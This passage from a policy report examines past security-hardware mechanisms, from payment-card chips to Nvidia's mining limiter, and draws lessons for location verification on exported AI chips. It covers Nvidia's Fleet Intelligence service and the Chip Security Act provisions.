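Three privacy groups called for a boycott. Intel responded by having the number switched off by default. The groups replied that software could turn it back on without the owner's knowledge, and they asked the Federal Trade Commission to force a recall. In April 2000 an unnamed Intel source said that the next processor would not have the feature, because the benefits were "not sufficient to overcome the bad rep it would give us". The remark appeared in a news story circulated by the mailing list Politech (2000).

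In The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000), Intel denied that pressure from privacy groups had killed the serial number, and a spokesman said that security companies had not adopted it. Microsoft had never used it and knew of no software company that had. The protests and the weak adoption probably both contributed. The protests hurt Intel mainly because it had no satisfied users to set against them. Intel abandoned the number 15 months after announcing it and pointed to the alliance behind the TPM as the better approach.

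### Moving the cost of fraud

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data for every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip generates a new code for each purchase. Britain switched to chip cards between 2002 and 2006, but American banks and shops were still waiting for each other to switch, because a chip made a purchase safer only if the shop's terminal could read it.

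The card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, ended the wait without a government mandate. In 2011 and 2012 they announced new rules on who would pay for counterfeit-card fraud in shops from 1 October 2015. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, describe the rules, which in outline were:

| | Shop can read chips | Shop can read only the stripe |
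|---|---|---|
| Bank issued a chip card | Bank pays | **Shop pays** |
| Bank issued a stripe-only card | Bank pays | Bank pays |

Apart from the cost of the cards, a bank could only gain by issuing chips, whether or not shops had installed chip terminals. There would be less counterfeiting in shops with terminals, and shops without them would bear the losses from it instead of the bank. Once customers carried chip cards, a shop could move those losses back to the bank by installing a terminal.

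Large shops had a much stronger incentive to install chip terminals. In the first year, shops lost more than 9 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) of the value of stripe transactions to fraud, but only about 0.02 basis points when both card and terminal used the chip. A shop with $1 million in card sales would therefore lose about $900 a year with the stripe and $2 with the chip. If a terminal cost $500, it would pay for itself in about seven months. A shop with $50,000 in card sales would save only $45 a year and would need 11 years to recover the cost.

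Some shops bought terminals and still had to pay for fraud, because a terminal had to be certified before it could accept chip cards and the queue for certification was long. Small and medium-sized shops seem to have waited longest. Visa responded by temporarily sparing shops the cost of counterfeit transactions under $25.

Chip use rose from less than 5 per cent of in-person card payments in 2015 to nearly 90 per cent for credit and ordinary debit cards in 2022, according to the Kansas City Fed. Digital Transactions gives a more recent figure of 93.5 per cent.

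The effect on fraud is much less clear. Visa's *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019) counts only shops that accept chips, so it leaves out the shops to which counterfeiters would have moved. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, looked at all in-person debit payments, apart from those with prepaid cards:

| Counterfeit fraud, in basis points | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
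|---|---|---|---|
| Networks such as Visa and Mastercard, traditionally used with a signature | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Networks that grew out of cash machines, traditionally used with a PIN | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 |

In France and Australia, the rate was around 0.1 basis points in 2021. Hayashi suggests that the American rate was higher partly because criminals could still exploit the magnetic stripe, which cards kept as a fallback. By 2021 shops bore more of the losses on the signature networks than banks did. The rule had spread the chip and shifted the cost, but counterfeit fraud on those networks had returned to its original level.

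### Locks on stolen phones

By 2013, smartphone theft was so common in American cities that prosecutors in San Francisco and New York were calling for a "kill switch" that would make a stolen phone useless. Handset makers had little to gain from one, according to experts cited in *Smartphone Kill-Switch Idea is DOA* (Cherney, 2013). When Samsung proposed to build one in, the phone carriers' trade group objected that hackers could use it to shut phones off, according to the ABA Journal's *Carriers nix proposed 'kill switch' solution to problem of rampant smartphone thefts*.

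Apple controlled the iPhone's software and could act without the carriers. In September 2013 it added Activation Lock in a free update. An erased iPhone has to contact Apple before anyone can use it again, and if the lock is on, Apple asks for the previous owner's password. Owners had to turn the lock on themselves until September 2014, when Apple made it the default, according to eWeek.

California had passed its law a month earlier. Kopytoff (2014) reported in *Smartphone thieves meet California's kill switch* that new phones would need an anti-theft lock, on by default, from July 2015. The law applied only to phones sold in California, but manufacturers were adding locks to phones sold worldwide, according to CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction*.

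The best evidence that the lock reduced theft comes from San Francisco. SFBay gives the number of robberies for iPhones and for all smartphones, and subtracting one from the other gives the rest:

| San Francisco robberies | 2013 | 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhones | 1,559 | 936 | −40% |
| Other smartphones | 809 | 792 | −2% |
| All smartphones | 2,368 | 1,728 | −27% |

Almost the whole fall was in robberies of iPhones, whereas better policing should have reduced robberies of other phones too. Some thieves may have switched to other brands, which would exaggerate the contrast, but total phone robberies also fell. California's law did not yet apply, so it cannot have caused the fall directly, though the prospect of a law may have encouraged Apple to act.

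Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. The *Wall Street Journal* compared iPhone thefts in four cities before and after September 2013. Thefts fell in San Francisco and Oakland, but the lock did not seem to work everywhere, according to IT Business Edge's *The smartphone kill switch evolves* (2015). Nationally, Consumer Reports estimated that phone thefts rose from 1.6 million in 2012 to 3.1 million in 2013, then fell to 2.1 million in 2014. Either 2013 was an exceptional year or the surveys are too imprecise to show much.

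Officials announced that smartphone theft in London had halved in the year after Apple introduced the lock, according to Fortune's *Those kill switches on smartphones are working* (2015). But the city still recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024, more than a decade after the lock appeared. The number fell to 71,867 in 2025 and by a further 19 per cent in the first eight months of 2026, according to figures in Telecompaper's *Mobile UK welcomes mobile phone theft crackdown in London* (2026).

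The police give Apple some of the credit for the recent fall. *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (The News International, 2026) reports that the two now share data on stolen phones, including whether the phones reconnect to a mobile network. But *How London police stole a march on the rampant phone theft* (Tahir, 2026) reports that the police also broke up a gang responsible for 40 per cent of the offences. They suspected the gang of smuggling up to 40,000 phones to China in a year. The locks had reduced what a thief could earn from a phone, but organised criminals could still make money by sending phones abroad in bulk.

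### One technology in two markets

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, are a form of confidential computing built into the main processor. Intel put SGX in ordinary PC processors and later in server processors.

The best-known use of SGX on PCs was copy protection. Playing an Ultra HD Blu-ray disc required SGX, which kept the film's decryption keys away from the PC's owner. This benefited the studios, but the owner could play the same film just as well on other equipment. Few other consumer programs came to depend on SGX. Intel left it out of new desktop processors in 2021 and confirmed in early 2022 that the next generation of consumer processors would not have it either. CyberLink, which makes disc-playing software, advised customers who wanted to watch these discs to keep their older processors.

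On servers, by contrast, Intel extended SGX to its main line of processors in 2021 and raised the largest protected memory area from 128 megabytes on early chips to 512 gigabytes per processor. The messaging service Signal had been using SGX since 2017 to match users' contacts on its servers without seeing their address books.

Researchers have broken SGX's protections many times since 2018. These attacks may have contributed to its removal from PCs, but they can't be the whole reason, because they also affected servers, where Intel kept SGX. Intel has explained little about the decision in public. The simplest explanation is that server customers, unlike PC buyers, were willing to pay for SGX.

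### A limit set by the seller

In February 2021 Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a gaming GPU designed to detect when it was being used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut its mining speed by about half. Miners had been buying so many gaming cards that gamers couldn't find any. By that summer, Nvidia had added the limiter to new cards across most of the range, but not to cards it had already sold.

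Nvidia could limit mining on its gaming cards without anyone's permission, because it wrote the firmware and the drivers. Miners lost out, since 100 limited cards produced only as much as 50 unlimited ones. Nvidia benefited by keeping its gaming customers and by selling miners a separate line of cards, which brought in $550 million in the financial year to January 2022. The benefit to gamers was less clear, because cards still sold well above their list prices for the rest of 2021.

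Nvidia accidentally disabled its mining limiter for some users within weeks of the launch, and by May 2022 miners could bypass it completely. Four months later Ethereum stopped using mining. The limiter no longer had a purpose, and Nvidia removed it in a driver update that October.

### Who gained, and compared with what

| Case | Who decided | Who paid | Who mainly benefited | What ended or completed adoption |
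|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | US government | Buyers, mostly the government | Police | Fears for foreign sales, 1997 |
| Pentium III serial number | Intel | Intel | IT departments and software publishers, in theory | No users and bad publicity, 2000 |
| Payment-card chips | Card networks | Banks and shops | Banks, and shops that adopted | New liability rule; nearly 90% of in-person payments by 2022 |
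| Phone locks | Apple, then California | Phone makers | Phone owners | Default setting in 2014, legal requirement in 2015 |
| SGX | Intel | Intel and server customers | Film studios on PCs; cloud customers on servers | Dropped from PCs, kept on servers |
| Mining limiter | Nvidia | Miners | Nvidia, perhaps gamers | End of Ethereum mining, 2022 |

Security hardware mostly spread where its owner benefited from it or where somebody changed who paid for losses, and mostly stalled where it served a third party. SGX is the clearest test, because Intel sold the same technology to two groups of buyers and kept it only for the group that benefited.

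Clipper shows that the owner's gain depends on the alternatives. Its 80-bit keys offered stronger encryption than the 56-bit federal standard, so a buyer without encryption would have gained from it. But that buyer could also get encryption without police access, from AT&T's original device or later from software. Chips with a location check likewise compete with chips without one, unless the buyer has no other way to get a chip.

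The mining limiter fits the pattern worst. It made the card less valuable to miners and didn't shift any liability, yet most new cards had it within months. Nvidia could impose it because demand far exceeded supply and buyers had few alternatives. The limiter is also the closest of the six to a governance mechanism for AI chips, since Nvidia makes those chips too and the limiter restricted what owners could do with their hardware. This suggests that Nvidia could put a location check on its new chips without waiting for customers to want one. It is less certain that Nvidia would choose to, because the limiter helped increase its sales and a location check might reduce them.

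The payment-card rule may be harder to copy for AI chips than it looks. The banks were already losing money to counterfeiters, so the card networks only had to decide who should bear the loss. When a smuggler diverts an AI chip, the seller has usually been paid and the harm falls on the public, so a government would have to create a liability before anyone could shift it to another party.

Widespread adoption also did not guarantee results. Chip cards came to be used for nearly 90 per cent of payments, but counterfeit fraud on some networks returned to its old level. After phone locks became standard, London still had tens of thousands of phone thefts a year. In both cases, criminals used methods that the mechanism did not cover.

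Six cases are too few to establish a rule, particularly when it is easier to see who benefited after the outcome is known. The selection is also skewed toward mechanisms that reached customers, because these leave sales figures and press reports, while mechanisms that companies dropped at the design stage leave almost no record. The real failure rate is therefore probably higher than these cases suggest.

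None of the six mechanisms had to withstand a state determined to evade it. Rohlf (2024) argues that an adversary trying to get around export controls would invest far more than anyone has spent on breaking into iPhones. The nearest comparison here is the London phone gang, which lacked a government's money and laboratories.

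## Starting with buyers: useful features and conditions of sale

Security hardware has mostly spread where its owners wanted it. One way to get governance functions onto AI chips before a law requires them is to bundle them with a feature that owners would switch on for their own reasons. If too few owners switch it on, the seller can make the feature a condition of buying the chip. Nvidia moved from the first approach to the second in less than a year.

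### Computing that the operator can't read

Suppose a hospital wants to run patient records through an AI model on a rented GPU. Whoever controls the server can normally read its memory, so the hospital has to trust the cloud company and its security. Confidential computing removes most of that need. The hospital's program runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the server's main processor encrypts. The program asks the GPU for an attestation, checks it, and agrees with the GPU on a temporary key, which they use to encrypt everything that passes between them. The GPU also blocks the rest of the server from its memory. The hospital releases the records only after it has checked attestations from both the processor and the GPU.

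Much of the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves. GPUs that train a model together exchange data constantly, while a finished model takes in and gives out fairly little, which probably explains most of the gap Asad and Grunseid measured between training models and running them. On a $100 million training run, a slowdown of at least 10 per cent would cost $10 million or more, and a developer that trusts its data centre has little reason to pay that. Confidential computing is therefore likely to spread first among those who run models, whereas proposals for metering mostly concern training.

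Microsoft and Google rent out H100s with confidential computing. WhatsApp uses confidential GPUs for functions such as summarising unread messages, which should prevent its owner, Meta, from reading them. No company seems to publish how many of its GPUs run in this mode.

A customer who wants privacy also gets attestation of the firmware and of the software loaded at launch, because the privacy depends on it. The privacy feature does not include location verification or usage metering. It can make one kind of oversight harder, because a cloud company that cannot read its customers' work cannot easily notice a prohibited training run. A regulator who wanted both privacy and oversight would need the customer's own software to report on the run, and would have to know in advance which software to trust.

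### Weights, thieves, faults and loans

AI developers have a related worry about their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A developer that rents chips can encrypt the weights and have a server release the key only to chips that pass attestation. The developer could also have the server refuse chips that are not on a list of approved devices or that fail a location check.

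This use comes closest to enforcement of any that buyers might want, because a chip that fails the check doesn't receive the model, and the developer has its own reasons to insist on the check. But it controls access only to that developer's weights, so a smuggled chip can still run any model whose weights are free to download.

Theft is a simpler case. At $30,000 per chip, a server with eight GPUs contains $240,000 worth of chips, and if it were stolen, its owner would want to find it and make it useless to the thief. Monitoring software installed on the server does neither very well, because a thief can remove it by wiping the disk. To survive wiping, a location function would have to be in the firmware, which would also make it more useful against smuggling.

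Nvidia opposes remote disabling and argued in August 2025 that hackers could exploit a kill switch, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). A lock that only the owner could set, like the one on an iPhone, might meet part of that objection. But it would do nothing about smuggling, because the smuggler is often the owner and would leave the lock off.

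Fleet monitoring has the most everyday appeal. A single faulty GPU can stall a job that runs on thousands, so operators want early warning of overheating, memory errors and inconsistent firmware. The same software can provide an inventory and a firmware check with little extra effort. It also records how busy each GPU is, which resembles metering, but the chip does not sign those figures.

Lenders may also support these mechanisms. Neoclouds borrow heavily against their GPUs, and CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion that way in 2023. A lender wants to know that the chips exist, that they are where the borrower says, and that the borrower has not pledged them twice. Attestation with a location check would verify much of this, and a borrower might accept it in exchange for a lower interest rate. There is no public sign yet that lenders demand it.

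| What the buyer wants | Governance function that comes with it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Private computing | Proof of firmware and of software at launch | Location and metering; the cloud company sees less |
| Protected weights | The same proof, with the key withheld on failure | Control over other models on the same chip |
| Recovery of stolen chips | Location, if the function is in firmware | Any check on a dishonest owner |
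| Early warning of faults | Inventory and firmware checks | Signed usage figures; proof of location |
| Cheaper loans | Inventory and location | Chips that nobody has borrowed against |

Researchers have broken some protected-execution hardware. A hospital may accept the remaining risk, because its cloud company has a reputation to lose and little to gain from stealing records. But a regulator deals with owners who have physical access to the chips and may gain millions from a false report. It should therefore treat a passed check as good evidence about an ordinary owner but weaker evidence about a rich, determined one, and keep some inspectors for large or suspicious fleets.

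### A root of trust that several makers share

Most designers have built their own roots of trust. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) compares those in Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, Google's TPUs (which rely on a Google security chip called Titan) and Microsoft's Cerberus system. A verifier checking all three has to learn each design and trust each company's description of it.

Caliptra is an attempt to give chipmakers a common root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched the project in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware. A chipmaker places the Caliptra circuit inside a larger chip. The circuit then produces attestations much as the H100's own root of trust does, but anyone can read Caliptra's design and firmware.

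Caliptra's founders include three of the four main American designers of AI chips, all but Amazon. Huawei was not a founder either. AMD has announced plans to build Caliptra into products from 2026. But companies that helped write the open design don't have to ship it in every chip or let outsiders verify the results.

With Caliptra in several makers' chips, a regulator could use much of the same software to check them all. A designer would have to add location checks, meters and expiring licences separately. The open design may reassure foreign buyers, who can inspect it for backdoors, though they cannot easily confirm that a finished chip matches it. Each maker still certifies the keys for its own chips, so Nvidia would keep its veto over checks on Nvidia chips.

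### Nvidia's tool, from option to condition

Nvidia's monitoring software became public in December 2025. Reuters reported, as relayed by TechInformed, that Nvidia had privately shown customers an optional service that could estimate which country a chip was in, built on the GPUs' confidential-computing features. Nvidia's own announcement instead focused on temperature, power and faults. Nvidia added that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, which it had a reason to stress because Chinese authorities had been questioning the chips' security.

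Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described location tracking as a possible deterrent to smuggling but identified its opt-in design as a limitation.

Nvidia released the finished service, Fleet Intelligence, for free in May 2026. The cloud companies Lambda and IREN had tried it early, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Lambda's chief scientific officer praised its alerts and reports, which benefit the owner. Participation was still voluntary.

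The first reported condition came six months later. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Providers could still decline to register if they did without the status.

On 16 November BIS announced new rules on remote access to advanced chips. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), the rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Ten days later, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) carried a report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers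 in all of these countries except Brazil.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It described the service as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits and said that it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

Nvidia gave no start date. It also did not say which chip generations the requirement covers or what would happen to a company that refused (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). It is unclear whether neoclouds have to enrol the chips they already own.

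No statute required Nvidia to do this, but the decision was probably not purely commercial. The announcement came two weeks after the BIS rules, while Congress was considering the Chip Security Act and preparing to question the company about chips reaching China. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Bloomberg's reporters saw it as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia most likely wanted to keep selling abroad and preferred its own terms to those that Congress might write.

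Some sellers see the same bargain. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new rules were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed screening. But he said that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence would help them get approval, "we're going to do it". He wanted access to chips, which a government and a supplier can both withhold, and the tool's dashboard had little to do with his answer.

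### What the software reports, and to whom

To join, a customer applies to Nvidia, which reviews the application. The customer then installs a small program, called the agent, on each server and enrols it with an expiring token. The server appears on the customer's dashboard within about five minutes. The agent should add little load, using less than 1 per cent of the processor's time and less than 500 MB of memory.

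The agent collects attestation evidence from the newer chips. It also collects each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory use and errors, along with details of the server's processor, disks, network and software. Nvidia has published the agent's code so customers can see what data leaves their machines.

According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, both Nvidia and the customer can see the data, and the service keeps it for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period. Nvidia also collects anonymous information about faults across all customers' fleets.

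It is less clear what BIS will see. Nvidia mentioned audits but did not say whether it would share data at other times. Customers can download their inventory as a spreadsheet, which they could easily edit before handing it over. An auditor should therefore request either the records directly from Nvidia or the signed evidence behind them.

The published documentation is weakest on location. The user guide describes "compute zones", groups of machines in the same data centre, state or country. Customers create the zones and assign machines to them, and a new machine is "Unassigned" until they do. Nvidia's *Usage*, a guide to the agent's commands, describes the zone as an optional label that the operator can overwrite or clear, so an auditor who relied on it would be relying on the owner's own claim.

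The version Reuters described would do better because it would rely on timing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted in December 2025 that Nvidia had not formally confirmed this ability. Nvidia now says Fleet Intelligence verifies location, but it does not seem to have published how.

Whether an owner can hide a chip's move to China depends on which message Nvidia times. If Nvidia times the chip's signed reply to a fresh challenge, the owner cannot make the reply arrive sooner than light allows. If it times an ordinary message from the agent, the owner can leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer promptly and fetch the signed evidence from China separately. The attestation would pass and the delay would look normal. Nvidia could show which message it times by publishing the method, which would give away little if the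 method relies on physics.

Accuracy is a smaller problem. Voltgrid News reports an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is too coarse to tell Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, but precise enough to tell either from Hainan in southern China, nearly 2,000 km away.

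Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper chips such as the H100 but does not attest them, so the chips do not sign the data it receives about them. Since the agent's code is public and the owner controls the server, a dishonest owner could modify the agent to report H100s as present months after they left the country. Nvidia could close much of this gap by extending attestation to Hopper chips, which already contain its keys.

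### About one chip in a hundred

Nvidia did not give the size of its installed base, so the share that 100,000 GPUs represent can only be estimated. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world's AI chips had the computing power of roughly 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. If Nvidia's chips supplied 60 per cent of that, they had the power of 12 million H100s. The share also depends on which chips customers enrolled, because a Blackwell GPU is about two and a half times as powerful as an H100.

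| If the 100,000 GPUs are all | H100-equivalents | Share of a base of 12 million | Share if the base has since doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 100,000 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Blackwell GPUs | 250,000 | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The best guess for Fleet Intelligence's share is about 1 per cent. "More than 100,000" could mean 150,000, but even 150,000 Blackwell GPUs would be only about 3 per cent of the smaller base. After several months of free and voluntary use, Fleet Intelligence had reached roughly the level Wave Systems estimated for trusted platform modules around 2011.

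Nvidia could have raised the figure by itself, because its cloud service, DGX Cloud, runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, which cannot all be in the total. The covered share is also an upper limit on attestation, because some of the covered chips may be Hoppers.

The new requirement could quickly raise coverage among the buyers who matter most for smuggling. Roughly 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power lies outside the United States and China. If non-US neoclouds owned half of that and enrolled their whole share, they would bring in about 9 per cent of the world total. The one-half share is a guess, and some of those chips are not Nvidia's.

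### How far a seller's terms reach

The agent only reads data, so it can't slow a chip, lock it or change its settings. The operator can stop it, run it offline or remove its enrolment with a single command. Enforcement therefore has to come from Nvidia's contracts and from how Nvidia responds when a machine stops reporting.

Nvidia has the leverage to enforce those contracts because neoclouds want more chips than it can supply. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that neoclouds must tell Nvidia who their customers are and what each one needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can reportedly also take chips back if the data centre meant for them falls behind schedule. The company declined to comment and has not published these terms.

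The customer lists could reveal Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, which a location check cannot do. Under the November rules, an overseas data centre needs a US licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. If the points are BIS's usual measure, that limit is roughly 760 H100s.

The threat of losing supply deters a buyer more if it expects to buy more chips later. Suppose a neocloud could make an extra $24 million by diverting 2,400 chips, and expects to earn $50 million from future purchases. If detection would cost it all of those earnings, diversion loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds 24/50, or 48 per cent. With $200 million of future earnings at stake, the threshold falls to 12 per cent. A shell company that buys only once has no future earnings to lose.

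That company may also fall outside the rule. Nvidia did not define a "non-US neocloud". IREN, one of the first users, is an Australian company with data centres in Canada and Texas, and the announcement leaves open whether a company's nationality or the location of its data centres decides. A buyer could claim that it is not a neocloud because it wants the chips for its own research. The shell company in the Malaysian case bought from a reseller, so it might never have signed anything with Nvidia.

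For the buyers it does reach, few alternatives are faster or cheaper than a condition of sale. The requirement was announced less than twelve months after the opt-in preview, although the keys had been in the chips for years. The software is free, and BIS did not have to hire anyone to write it.

Nvidia can also withdraw the condition as quickly as it imposed it. It could exempt a large customer, stop asking about missing machines or drop the requirement when Congress loses interest, perhaps without anyone outside noticing. Buyers who object can ask AMD or Google for chips instead, so Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the terms mild. Public reporting would help and needs no legislation. If Nvidia published every quarter how many chips it had sold to non-US neoclouds, how many had passed a signed location check and how many had stopped responding, outsiders could at least see the condition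 weaken.

Extending the terms to resellers and server makers would be even more valuable. Nvidia could require them to sell only to buyers who enrol, and to pass on each chip's serial number and the buyer's name. Buyers could still give false names, but if a chip failed to reply, investigators would be able to trace it to a particular sale and to the seller, which expects to need more chips from Nvidia next year.

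## Requiring the mechanism by law

Nvidia can drop its condition for neoclouds at any time, and the condition does not cover other designers' chips. The US government can fix both problems. BIS can make export licences conditional on the buyer accepting the check, or Congress can pass a statute ordering BIS to require the check for a whole class of exports.

### A condition on a licence

The United States came close to the licence route in January 2025. The Biden administration's Framework for AI Diffusion let BIS approve trusted data-centre operators in advance to import large numbers of chips without a licence for each shipment. An operator with worldwide approval had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the United States and 18 close allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. BIS could not enforce these limits without knowing where the chips were,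 and the rule accepted delay-based location checks as evidence.

The bargain also suited operators, because those approved gained a steady supply of chips, and a location check is a small burden compared with months of waiting for licences.

The framework was abandoned before anyone could see whether the authorisation worked. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the framework's requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and told BIS staff not to enforce it. The administration said the rules would have stifled American innovation. Location checks were a minor part of the framework and do not seem to have been the reason for the decision.

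BIS's November 2026 rules require licences for chip exports to Malaysia and four other countries with a raised risk of diversion. BIS could also make a signed location check a condition of those licences without waiting for Congress, and the condition would bind buyers who have no other legal way to get the chips.

A licence condition applies only where a licence is required, so a smuggler can avoid it by setting up the next shell company in a country that needs no licence. It is also easy to remove, since the 2025 authorisation was abandoned four months after it was announced.

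### Nineteen months of redrafting

The effort to require the mechanism by statute began in May 2025, the month the framework ended, when Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act. CSIS presents the bill as a response to the diversion of chips to China. It gave the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. Exporters would also have had to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

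Lawmakers then rewrote the bill several times. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), changed it to direct Commerce to issue standards for "chip security mechanisms". Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, drafted a version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), for that year's defence bill, but the Act did not become law as part of that bill.

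In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version by 42 votes to 0. The change in wording probably made the unanimous vote easier:

| Version | Deadline for the requirement | What would satisfy it | How far Commerce must go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill as introduced, May 2025 | 180 days | Location verification | Techniques feasible at the time |
| House committee, March 2026 | One year | A choice of methods, including on-site audits | "To the maximum extent practicable" |
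| Proposed House amendment, June 2026 | One year | The same choice | As far as Commerce's own recommendations go |

The committee's version, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, no longer guarantees that anyone will ping a chip, because Commerce could meet the requirement with inspections alone. The phrase "maximum extent practicable" requires Commerce to do as much as it can, but Commerce could also use it as an excuse to skip whatever it finds impracticable.

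In July 2026 the bill and two others got a place in the Senate's defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that all three would be in the manager's amendment, a package of changes assembled by the senators in charge of a bill. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which restricts sales of chipmaking equipment. The think tank American Compass published a letter urging Congress to keep all three in the final bill.

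Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the deal needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure in the final text is very likely to become law.

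The final text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) came out on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported that day, in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that it runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on it as early as the same week, and the Senate and the president would also have to approve it.

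Politics seems to have helped the bills more than any new evidence about the technology. Shepardson and Freifeld trace the bills' momentum to lawmakers' scrutiny of China's access to American chips, which followed revelations about a relationship between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang has denied sharing sensitive information. Congress may lose interest once the scandal fades, and Commerce would then write the detailed rules with few people paying attention.

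### What the June wording would require

Huizenga's June proposal, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sets out the requirement in detail. Negotiators could change any of it before December, so companies that must comply should follow the enacted text.

The amendment would order the Secretary of Commerce to require a chip security mechanism for every covered product exported, re-exported between foreign countries, or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether the product has gone illegally to a destination of concern. Those destinations are countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and any others the Secretary adds.

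The amendment covers advanced chips, and computers containing them, designed or marketed for data centres. It does not cover ordinary central processors, network switches, gaming hardware or any chips inside the United States. TSMC would have no duties, because the amendment exempts companies that only manufacture chips.

The rule would apply when a chip is moved, even if it is not sold. A cloud company that ships its own chips to its own data centre in another country has exported them, so the rule would cover the TPUs Google keeps as well as the GPUs Nvidia sells. It would also cover a reseller in Malaysia that passes chips to a local shell company. Chips already abroad would come under the rule only if somebody moved them to another country or transferred them to a new owner.

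Four kinds of mechanism would count:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations by a company that all its chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- anything else that the Secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not been diverted.

In the amendment, "attestation" means a company's declaration that it still has its chips. Unlike attestation in chip security, it doesn't require a chip to sign anything. Only a company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary, or another entity that the Secretary judges reliable could make this declaration. An American company would also have to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

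A declaration of this kind suits the hyperscalers, which own most of the world's AI computing power and have little reason to sell chips to smugglers. It would become a loophole if Commerce were lenient in deciding which foreign companies are reliable. ARI's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, a supporters' summary from July, describes the Act as requiring exported chips to have location-verification mechanisms. Under the House wording, a declaration or an audit could replace the mechanism.

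If the president signed the bill at the end of 2026, these would be the deadlines:

| Step | Time after signing | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to require | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes proposed rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rules and the requirement itself | One year | December 2027 |
| First report on stronger mechanisms, then one a year for three years | Two years | December 2028 |
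| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms in the first report | Up to two years after the assessment | December 2030 |

The first report matters because Commerce has to impose the requirement only "to the extent consistent with" its own recommendations. An unenthusiastic department could recommend audits, and the law would then oblige it to require them.

The amendment also limits the first requirement to techniques that were feasible on the day of signing. Under it, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. This limit matters little for ping-based checks, since recent Nvidia chips already have the keys. But the law would do nothing for tamper-resistant metering, which needs new circuits.

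Several of the strongest provisions are optional. The final rule "may" require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. The Secretary "may" keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user, and "may" demand the information needed to maintain it. IAPS proposed a similar central registry in 2024, because a measured location is useful only if it can be compared with a record of where the chip should be.

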